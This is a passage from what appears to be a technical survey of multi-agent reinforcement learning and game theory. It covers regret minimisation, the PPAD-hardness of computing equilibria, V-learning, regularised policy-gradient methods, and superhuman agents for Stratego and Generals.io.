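Now let a device pick one of the $T$ rounds at random and have every agent play its policy from that round. An agent that leaves beforehand and commits to $a'$ gains, on average,

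$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a',\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi^t)\big]\ \le\ \frac{R_i}{T}.$$

If every agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon T$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone, so the device's distribution is an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

Hedge is one algorithm with low regret. After each round, it multiplies the probability of every action $a$ by $e^{\eta u_i(a,\pi_{-i}^t)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $A$ actions and a suitable $\eta$, its regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln A/2}$, whatever the other agents do. With ten actions, about 115 rounds bring the error down to 0.1, regardless of how many other agents there are.

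The agents must all use policies from the same round. Suppose the two friends who want to meet go to the opera together in odd rounds and to the football in even ones. If they draw one round at random and both use it, they always meet and get 1.5 each on average. If each draws a separate round, they miss each other half the time and average 0.75 each. Either friend could then average 1 by always going to their favourite.

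### Two limits on reaching a Nash equilibrium

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class PPAD. PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to the following one. In a huge directed graph, each node has at most one predecessor and one successor, and two small circuits compute these neighbors. Given a node where a line starts, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist, but if the nodes have 100-bit labels, the line may pass through $10^{30}$ of them.

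No method can find a Nash equilibrium of every game in polynomial time, even with access to all the payoffs and control of all the agents, unless PPAD-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. This limit also applies to independent learners, because one computer could simulate them all. It does not apply to special classes such as two-player zero-sum games, but finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete for some mean-field games.

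Rough approximations are also easier to compute. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It finds policies from which neither agent can gain more than about 0.31 by changing its own policy alone. The problem is PPAD-complete when the error must shrink polynomially with the size of the game (reviewed in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, 2026).

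In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved a theorem that relies on no unproved assumption but covers fewer methods. It applies to uncoupled learning rules, in which an agent's updates may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the others' payoffs. The rules must also change the policies smoothly in continuous time, without randomness or memory. No such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games that have a single Nash equilibrium.

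The proof considers games, such as matching pennies, in which each agent has two actions and the only equilibrium is fully mixed. If the others keep to their equilibrium policies, agent $i$ is indifferent between its actions, so all its policies are best responses. Any policy of agent $i$ near its equilibrium policy would itself be part of the equilibrium if the other agents had certain different payoffs. Agent $i$ does not know their payoffs, so its learning rule must not move it from any of these policies while the others keep to theirs. Its movement therefore does not change with its own policy, and the matrix of derivatives has zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues then sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as stable convergence requires.

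The theorem does not apply to rules that use memory and randomness. For example, agents can switch policies at random until none has much regret, but this search may take extremely long in a large game.

### Why the regret argument breaks in Markov games

The regret proof also works for Markov games if whole policies take the place of actions, but Hedge would then need a weight for each policy, and there are too many. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, an agent has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies, not counting those that depend on the history.

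A cheaper idea is to run a separate no-regret algorithm for every state and step, with $Q$-values as payoffs. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain why this fails. Over $T$ episodes, agent $i$'s total gain from switching to a policy $\mu$ that ignores the past is

$$\sum_{t,h,s}d^{\mu}_{t,h}(s)\sum_a\big[\mu_h(a\mid s)-\pi^t_{i,h}(a\mid s)\big]Q^t_{i,h}(s,a),$$

where $d^{\mu}_{t,h}(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ of episode $t$ if the agent follows $\mu$. These weights depend on the others' policies, so they change from episode to episode, and the agent does not know them.

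Suppose an agent always goes right in some state, while going left would be worth 1 more in odd episodes and 1 less in even ones. If all episodes count equally, the agent has no regret in that state. But if another agent blocks the path to the state in even episodes, a policy that heads there gains 1 by going left every time it arrives.

A deviating agent can also gain by remembering earlier steps. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives a two-step example. The second agent picks move 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats it in the second. The first agent earns 1/2 if the second agent picks move 1, and another 1/2 if it matches the second agent's move in the second step. On average, the first agent earns 1/2 with any policy that ignores the past, but 3/4 if it uses its first reward to infer the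 second agent's move and then matches it.

The same happens if a device draws the second agent's policy from a record of episodes, half played with "always 1" and half with "always 2". A mixture of policies should therefore be compared against deviations that use the past as well. Foster and colleagues note that an algorithm by Erez and colleagues keeps every agent's regret to order $T^{3/4}$ against deviations that ignore the past.

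### Stationary equilibria

A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium specifies a fixed distribution over joint actions for each state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding an approximate one is PPAD-hard, even with two agents and a discount factor of 1/2.

The hardness proof uses games in which only one agent acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate and every coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium. The probability of an action in a state represents a value in a circuit, and the rewards and transitions give the agents an incentive to choose probabilities that satisfy the circuit's gates. An equilibrium therefore yields values that approximately satisfy every gate, and finding such values is PPAD-hard.

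This hardness result holds for a constant error if the equilibrium must leave no agent able to gain by deviating from any starting state. If the condition applies only to the starting distribution, the proof covers only errors that shrink as the number of states grows. Hardness for a constant error then depends on the conjecture, called PCP for PPAD, that satisfying most of a circuit's gates is as hard as satisfying all of them.

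Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete even without turn-taking, in games where both agents affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions. However, no-regret learning in these games efficiently finds a distribution over whole stationary policies, from which the agents draw once at the start. This shared draw links their behaviour across states, which a separate distribution for each state cannot do.

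The problem also becomes easy if the distribution may depend on the step number. Given the full game, a planner can use linear programming to find an equilibrium for every state at the last step, add the resulting values to the rewards one step earlier, and repeat back to the first step. In a discounted game, it can ignore everything after a certain number of steps. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also give an algorithm that learns such an equilibrium from play in polynomial time, if the agents share random bits.

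### Extracting a Nash equilibrium from a mixture

Independent learners produce a list of product policies, that is, joint policies in which the agents randomise separately. If all of them have low regret, the list is a coarse correlated equilibrium that consists of relatively few product policies. Foster and colleagues call such an equilibrium sparse, and proved that computing one is hard even for a central algorithm that knows the game. Their argument turns any sparse equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game:

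1. Take a two-player matrix game with $n$ actions per agent, and build a Markov game that repeats it for $H=n$ steps. The state records earlier actions but does not affect the rewards.
2. Suppose an algorithm finds $T$ product policies, each depending only on the state and step, whose uniform mixture is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.
3. Let one agent deviate. It does not know which of the $T$ policies the device drew, but it sees the opponent's moves. It gives each candidate equal weight and, after every step, multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed move.
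4. The weighted average of the candidates predicts the opponent's next move. The total prediction error over the episode, measured by relative entropy, is at most $\ln T$ on average. The agent can therefore nearly best-respond at most steps.
5. If none of the pairs of action distributions in the list were close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, at least one agent would gain too much by deviating in this way. Some pair must therefore be close to one, and the algorithm can find it by checking every policy, state and step.

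For example, with a million policies and 1,000 steps, the predicted probability of any set of moves is off by at most about 0.08 on average. The argument works as long as $T$ is not exponential in $H$. So no polynomial-time method can guarantee low regret for agents whose policies ignore the past, unless PPAD-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

If policies can depend on past play, the opponent could notice a player's deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third agent, the kibitzer, who advises one of the players to take an action. The kibitzer earns what that player would gain by following the advice, and the player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always earn at least zero, so the others cannot deter it by punishment. The result for three agents assumes that no randomised algorithm can solve PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time. The case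 of two agents whose policies depend on past play remained open.

When the game is unknown, any algorithm that outputs fewer than exponentially many product policies with low regret needs a number of queries to the game exponential in the number of agents $m$. This further limit does not depend on PPAD.

### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid this barrier because their agents end up with a much larger mixture. For every state $s$ and step $h$, each agent keeps a value estimate $V_h(s)$, a visit count and a bandit algorithm. A bandit algorithm sees only the loss of the action it chose, yet keeps its regret low even if the losses change arbitrarily. With rewards between 0 and 1, the estimates start at their maximum, $H+1-h$. At each step, the agent does the following:

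1. It draws an action from the bandit algorithm's current policy and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. If this is the $t$-th visit, it moves $V_h(s)$ towards $r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t$ with step size $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ and caps the result at $H+1-h$. The bonus $\beta_t$ encourages exploration.
3. It gives the bandit algorithm the loss $\big(H-r-V_{h+1}(s')\big)/H$ for the chosen action, and the algorithm updates its policy.

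The step size gives more weight to recent visits. At $H=10$, the hundredth visit has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in an ordinary average. The agents never store values for joint actions or observe each other's moves.

Independent learners can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ is the number of states and $A is the largest number of actions available to any agent. With 20 agents, five actions each, ten states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $5\times10^8$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound, for a centralised method, gives about $10^{22}$.

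The equilibrium is not the last policy, nor a uniform mixture of the policies the agents played. To play it, the agents do the following:

1. They draw an episode $k$ at random from the training record.
2. In state $s$ at step $h$, they look up all visits to this state and step before episode $k$. They draw one of them, with the weight it has in the value estimate, and set $k$ to the episode in which it happened.
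3. They play the policies they used on that visit and repeat step 2 in the next state.

All agents must draw the same indices, or they will combine policies from different episodes. They saw the same states during training, so their visit counts agree, and sharing one random seed before play is enough to make their draws match. In two-player zero-sum games they do not need the shared seed, because independent draws give an approximate Nash equilibrium.

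Since $k$ can change at every step, writing the result as a mixture of product policies may take as many as $K^{KHS+1}$ of them after $K$ training episodes. This is why V-learning does not contradict the hardness result. Foster and colleagues point out that the hardness result also implies that V-learning cannot guarantee low regret during training, unless PPAD-complete problems are easy.

### Low regret without shared randomness

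In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an algorithm that keeps regret low during play without shared randomness, even against deviations that depend on the past. With full feedback, the uniform mixture of the policies from $T$ episodes is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

Each agent runs an optimistic version of mirror descent in every state, a no-regret method related to Hedge. The learning rate at step $h$ is proportional to $T^{-\alpha_h}$, where

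$$\alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

With $H=10$ and a million episodes, this factor is about $4\times10^{-6}$ at the first step and 0.64 at the last. The policies at the early steps hardly change, so the probabilities of reaching later states change slowly and the agents can adapt to them.

The bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. Ignoring constants, it is about $2\times10^{10}$ episodes for an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$ at $H=10$, and $2\times10^{20}$ at $H=20$. The constants matter a lot because the bound raises them to the same power as $1/\varepsilon$. With two agents and two actions each, the constant is at least 26,000 at $H=10$, so the bound exceeds $10^{56}$ episodes.

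In a discounted game, the agents can ignore rewards far in the future. For $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 0.1, the algorithm plans 51 steps ahead, and halving the error adds about seven more. For a fixed game and discount factor, the number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial, of the form $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but more slowly than an exponential.

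Yorulmaz and colleagues also adapted the extraction argument to discounted games. They showed that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sparse equilibrium with polynomially small error. A gap remains between the two results.

### The PPAD assumptions in late 2026

The basic assumption here, that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, would be false if P equalled NP. AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, says that OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 open problems in October did not bring the P versus NP question closer to an answer. The question was still open on 3 December, when the same blog published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

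The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is less secure. Yorulmaz and colleagues use a form stating that finding another end of a line takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ for circuits of size $n$. The ordinary exponential time hypothesis makes a similar claim about SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on Computational Complexity, refers to an algorithm that refutes the ordinary hypothesis. A formula of size proportional to $n$ can express that a node is an end of a line, so a faster SAT algorithm also finds such ends faster. The refutation therefore undermines this form of the PPAD hypothesis.

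The lower bound for discounted games may still hold, because it needs only a weaker version of the assumption that allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (October 2026) still assumes this version. Whether the weaker assumption holds depends on how much time the new SAT algorithm saves.

PCP for PPAD is still a conjecture. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for some versions of the circuit problem in which a large enough share of the gates may fail. These algorithms don't refute the conjecture, but they limit how strong it can be.

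### Are hard games rare?

The hardness results all concern the worst case, and their proofs use artificial games. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed in 2007 that two-player games with random payoffs usually have a Nash equilibrium in which each agent mixes only a few actions, so a short search finds one. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested their algorithm on four small Markov games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. In all four, the amount agents could gain by deviating fell over 1,000 episodes with full feedback. But the agents in these games reached every state at least 5% of the time whatever they did, which makes learning easier.

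However, hard games are not isolated exceptions. Chen, Deng and Teng showed in 2006 that small random changes to the payoffs do not make Nash equilibria easy to compute in general, unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time. The construction of Foster and colleagues is also quite ordinary apart from its matrix game, which it simply repeats many times.

For a particular game, researchers can directly check how much each agent could gain by deviating. This is harder for a mixture than for a single joint policy, because the best deviation may depend on inferring from the other agents' moves which joint policy was drawn from the mixture.

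## Regularised policy gradients in two-player zero-sum games

The small penalty that turned the outward spiral in matching pennies into an inward one is a form of regularisation. Regularisation is a main part of the policy-gradient methods that now beat the best human players in some large two-player zero-sum games.

### What a pull towards the centre changes

Suppose each agent in matching pennies adds a pull of strength $\tau$ towards the centre, where it tosses a fair coin. The updates become

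$$x'=x+\eta(y-\tau x),\qquad y'=y-\eta(x+\tau y),$$

and each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$, this factor is 0.9125, and after 100 steps the agents are at 1% of their original distance. The factor is below 1 as long as $\eta$ is below $2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, so a weaker pull needs smaller steps.

Here the centre happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose the first agent's payoff is $(x-0.5)(y-0.5)$ and the second agent's is its negative. A match on tails is then worth more than a match on heads. At the equilibrium, $x=y=0.5$, both agents show heads 75% of the time. With $\tau=0.5$, the agents settle at 60% and 80% heads, and their possible gains from switching add up to 0.20. With $\tau=0.1$, the gains add up to 0.05, but the learning rate must stay below about 0.2 instead of 0.8.

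One way to remove this bias is to let the pull fade during training. Another is to keep $\tau$ fixed and move the reference, the point the agents are pulled toward. Each time the agents settle, their current policies become the new reference. In this game, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\tau/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, or 0.45 at $\tau=0.5$, and after three rounds the agents show heads 78% and 77% of the time. A stronger pull makes the agents settle faster but closer to the old reference, so they need more rounds.

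### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Let $q(a)$ be the value of action $a$ under the current joint policy. The agent's next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big[\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\rho$. The three terms do different jobs:

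- The first is the expected value. On its own, it would put all the probability on the best action.
- The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which is usually uniform.
- The third keeps the new policy close to the current one. A smaller $\eta$ means a smaller step.

The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

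With $\tau=0$, this update is Hedge. With a uniform magnet, the exponent $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ evens out the probabilities. If two actions are equally good and the current policy gives them 90% and 10%, the next policy gives them 89% and 11% at $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$.

When the policies stop changing, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{q(a)/\tau}$, which is Tan's exponential rule with temperature $\tau$. A joint policy in which every agent plays such a smoothed best response is a quantal response equilibrium. The 2022 paper gives a version of the algorithm that approaches this equilibrium at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. However, a quantal response equilibrium is generally still exploitable. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent with a fading pull or a moving magnet.

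### Regularised Nash dynamics

Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, does have a proof for a moving reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop of three steps:

1. Change the rewards. If agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its opponent takes $a_{-i}$, agent $i$ receives
$$r_i-\tau\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\tau\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$
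2. Let the agents learn in the changed game until their policies settle. Each action's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage:
$$\frac{d}{dt}\pi_i(a)=\pi_i(a)\Big[Q_i(a)-\sum_b\pi_i(b)\,Q_i(b)\Big].$$
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference $\rho$ and start again.

When an agent takes an action more often than its reference policy does, a penalty is subtracted from its reward and added to its opponent's, so the modified game is still zero-sum. In a matrix game, the distance to the fixed point of step 2 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$, and the sequence of fixed points converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where $\tau$ is 0.2 and both agents start by playing heads with probability 99.9%.

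| | First agent shows heads | Second agent shows heads | Sum of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.00 |
| First fixed point | 89.6% | 26.3% | 1.27 |
| Second fixed point | 47% | 39% | 0.28 |
| Third fixed point | 48% | 50% | 0.05 |

PPO has simpler versions of the same components. For an agent with $A$ actions, the divergence from the uniform policy is $\log A$ minus the policy's entropy, so an entropy bonus has the same effect as a uniform magnet. Clipping replaces the third term in magnetic mirror descent, although it removes the incentive for large steps instead of penalising them.

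| | Pull | Reference | Control of the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | entropy bonus | uniform | clipping |
| Magnetic mirror descent | divergence from the magnet | usually uniform | divergence from the current policy |
| R-NaD | payments between the agents | last fixed point | learning rate and gradient clipping |

### A convergence theorem for hidden information

Researchers developed these methods mainly for games with hidden information, such as poker. An agent in such a game chooses its action based on its information state, everything it has observed and done so far. Shapley's value iteration does not work here because a position has no value of its own. The value of betting with a strong hand, for example, depends on how often the agent also bets with weak ones.

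Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, nevertheless proved that regularised policy gradients converge in two-player zero-sum games of this kind, if the agents never forget what they have seen and done. The last iterate is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after a number of updates and sampled games that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. The theorem covers ordinary policy gradients with either action probabilities or softmax parameters, as well as natural policy gradient. It has three conditions:

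- Every action keeps some minimum probability.
- At the start of each game, each agent has a small probability $\gamma$ of picking one of its information states at random and playing the actions that lead there. It then returns to its policy.
- The agents take turns to update, and one learns faster than the other, as in the method of Daskalakis and colleagues.

The proof uses a change of variables. Let $\mu_i(s,a)$ be the product of agent $i$'s own probabilities for the actions leading to information state $s$ and for action $a$ at $s$. The expected payoff is linear in $\mu_i$, although it is not concave in the agent's policy. Recovering the policy from $\mu_i$ requires dividing by the product of the agent's probabilities for the actions leading to $s$. This magnifies small errors when that product is close to zero, so the agents must explore. With regularisation, an agent can gain at most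 a constant times the squared norm of its gradient by changing its policy, so a policy with a tiny gradient is nearly optimal against the current opponent.

The regulariser is the entropy (or a similar quantity) summed over the information states that the agents pass through, so the agents can estimate it from sampled games. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) introduced it in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They proved only that some policy during the run comes close to the regularised equilibrium, without a polynomial bound.

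The theorem does not cover the methods used on large games, because it assumes separate parameters for every information state and large games need neural networks. Kalogiannis and Farina also list no guarantee for magnetic mirror descent when both agents update simultaneously from their $Q$-values, which is how it works as a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Three rival families

Plain self-play can cycle, so researchers spent about a decade adapting older algorithms with convergence proofs to neural networks. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) divides these algorithms into three families.

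In fictitious play, each agent repeatedly computes a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies, and the averages converge to an equilibrium. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates this with two networks, one that learns a best response and one that imitates the average policy. Fictitious play converges slowly even with exact calculations. After 512 iterations in three board games with hidden moves, its average policies were 190 to 800 times as exploitable as those of a regret-minimising method.

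The double oracle method keeps a list of policies for each agent. It computes an equilibrium of the matrix game in which the agents choose from their lists, then adds to each list a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with rock, the method adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the uniform mixture. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the laser-tag tests, use reinforcement learning to find each best response. Each addition therefore requires a training run, and large games may need very many additions.

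Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a separate no-regret algorithm in every information state and weights the values there by the probability that the opponent and chance allow play to reach that state. With these weights, low regret in every information state means low regret in the whole game, so the average policies converge to an equilibrium. CFR is the standard method for games small enough to store in a table. But an agent that learns from sampled games has to divide rewards by the probability of the actions that led to them, which makes the estimates very noisy in long games. ESCHER, a neural version of CFR, avoids this division, but it has to gather data with uniformly random actions and may rarely reach the positions that matter.

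### Why exploitability is hard to measure

Computing exploitability requires finding best responses. In a game with hidden information, a best response must account for every hidden situation the opponent could be in, weighted by its probability under the opponent's policy. This is infeasible in Stratego, a board game with about $10^{535}$ possible states.

A common substitute is to train an attacker against the frozen policy. If the attacker learns a policy $\hat\pi_i$, then

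$$V_i^{(\hat\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi}\ \le\ \max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi},$$

because the maximum on the right includes $\hat\pi_i$. The attacker's gain is thus only a lower bound. If it gains little, either the policy is sound or the attacker has trained badly.

Many studies instead let algorithms play each other, or compute exact exploitability in tiny games. Head-to-head results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leduc poker, the most common tiny game, has 936 information states, so agents meet the same ones repeatedly, whereas in a large game they have to play well in situations they have never seen. In MIT News' *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, Sokota says the strengths of policy gradients went unnoticed for so long partly because rigorous evaluation was lacking.

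### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five much larger games. It uses the same change of variables as the convergence proof, which makes the representation roughly 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree. A calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

| Game | States | Information states | First player's equilibrium payoff |
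|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In the four board games, players do not see their opponent's moves. A player who tries to move to an occupied cell must choose another in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the abrupt versions. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Exploitability here is half the sum of the two agents' possible gains, which is what a worst-case opponent earns on average if it plays each side half the time.

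The study compared NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD with three generic policy-gradient methods. These were PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent, which the researchers implemented as PPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the current policy. All seven used networks of the same size and trained for 10 million steps per run. The experiment had two stages:

1. For tuning, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings of each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds per setting. This took 5,250 runs.
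2. For evaluation, they ran the five best settings of each algorithm in each game again, with ten new seeds. This took another 1,750 runs and avoided rewarding settings that had merely been lucky.

The generic methods achieved the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did much worse in all five games. PSRO did badly in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and in abrupt dark hex. In ordinary dark hex, where the first player can force a win, PSRO under some settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

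Giving PSRO more time for each best response did not help. In the four board games, the best tenth of its original settings had an exploitability below about 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is the worst possible. With up to 20 times as many episodes per best response, that cutoff rose to between 0.88 and 0.97. Even the better methods were not always close to an equilibrium. A separate check used learned attackers to estimate the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent, which was around 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. An opponent that averages 0.20 per game wins 60% of the time if there are no draws.

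The entropy bonus made a large difference. On average, the generic methods did best with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Many earlier comparisons may therefore have used PPO with too little regularisation for this kind of game.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one member of each rival family, although there are dozens of variants. In most cases they varied numerical settings only within a factor of eight of the defaults, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The defaults may also have favoured policy gradients, whose entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent that had used two of the same games. NFSP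 started from settings for Leduc poker.

### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat and colleagues used R-NaD to train a neural network, DeepNash, through self-play alone and without search. They replaced the reference policy after a fixed number of learning steps and gradually shifted from the old reward change to the new one. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the games platform Gravon and placed third in the platform's all-time ranking.

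In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went well beyond this level for a few thousand dollars. Their agent, Ataraxos, learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). A second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces so that the agent can search through plausible positions during play. Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the agent's strategy stayed fixed throughout the series, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses.

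Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the area around their own cells, and try to capture each other's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. They used PPO with an entropy bonus and a reward only for winning or losing. They did not use human games or a pool of past opponents. They also left out the extra penalty of magnetic mirror descent, and training remained stable. The agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games over two months and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

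Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's weights. Averaging weights differs from averaging policies, but after early training the averaged network was consistently stronger than the latest one, by an average of 65 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. They also tried three schedules for reducing the learning rate and the entropy bonus, with similar results, whereas Sokota and colleagues had described their own schedules as critical.

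Search methods can also reach this level. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, a superhuman program for a version of chess in which players cannot see the whole board, and attribute its performance to advances in search methods for games with hidden information.

### Winning is not the same as equilibrium

None of these match records measures exploitability. Human opponents have little time to learn how to exploit an agent, so their losses give only a weak lower bound on its exploitability. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, while a learned attacker could play millions.

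A high win rate also does not mean that a policy is close to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" wins every game against "always rock", whereas the equilibrium policy wins only a third. DeepNash lost about 2% of its games against one of the weaker Stratego programs, and Perolat and colleagues point out that even an exact equilibrium policy might lose some of those games.

### Why the guarantees stop at two players

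In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least its equilibrium value against any opponent. With three agents, a policy from one equilibrium may do badly if the others play policies from a different one. Finding an equilibrium is also much harder. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third agent that has no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' rewards. A fast method for finding equilibria in all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve PPAD-complete problems quickly. Some special classes, such as zero-sum polymatrix games, remain easier.

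Regularisation doesn't solve the problem of multiple equilibria either. If the two drivers from the earlier example are regularised towards choosing roads at random, they converge to the coin-toss equilibrium, the worst of the three, whenever $\tau$ is above 0.5. With weaker regularisation they mostly take separate roads, but which driver takes which road depends on their initial policies. Straka and colleagues' simulator also supports team games and free-for-all games with more players, but they have so far trained agents only for one-against-one games.

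## Multi-agent actor-critic methods and what a centralised critic changes

In a simulator, the training software has access to the full state of the game, including what each agent cannot see, and to every agent's actions. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, agents may use this information while they learn, but each finished policy must choose its actions from that agent's own observations. Actor-critic methods suit this arrangement because only the actor chooses actions. The critic is used only during training, to compute advantages, so its inputs can include anything the simulator provides.

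Critics differ in their inputs. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One agent shows heads, and its partner picks at random. The table gives the estimate each type of critic makes, where $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history (everything it has observed and done), $s$ is the full state and $a$ is the joint action.

| Critic | Estimates | Value in the matching game | Used in |
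|---|---|---|---|
| Local history | $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ or $V_i(h_i)$ | 0.5 | independent actor-critic, independent PPO |
| Global state | $V(s)$ | 0.5 | MAPPO |
| State and joint action | $Q(s,a)$ | 1 if the partner shows heads, 0 if tails | COMA, MADDPG |

The joint-action critic is the most precise of the three. Later analysis showed that this precision often doesn't make the agents learn better, although researchers had long assumed it would.

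### MADDPG

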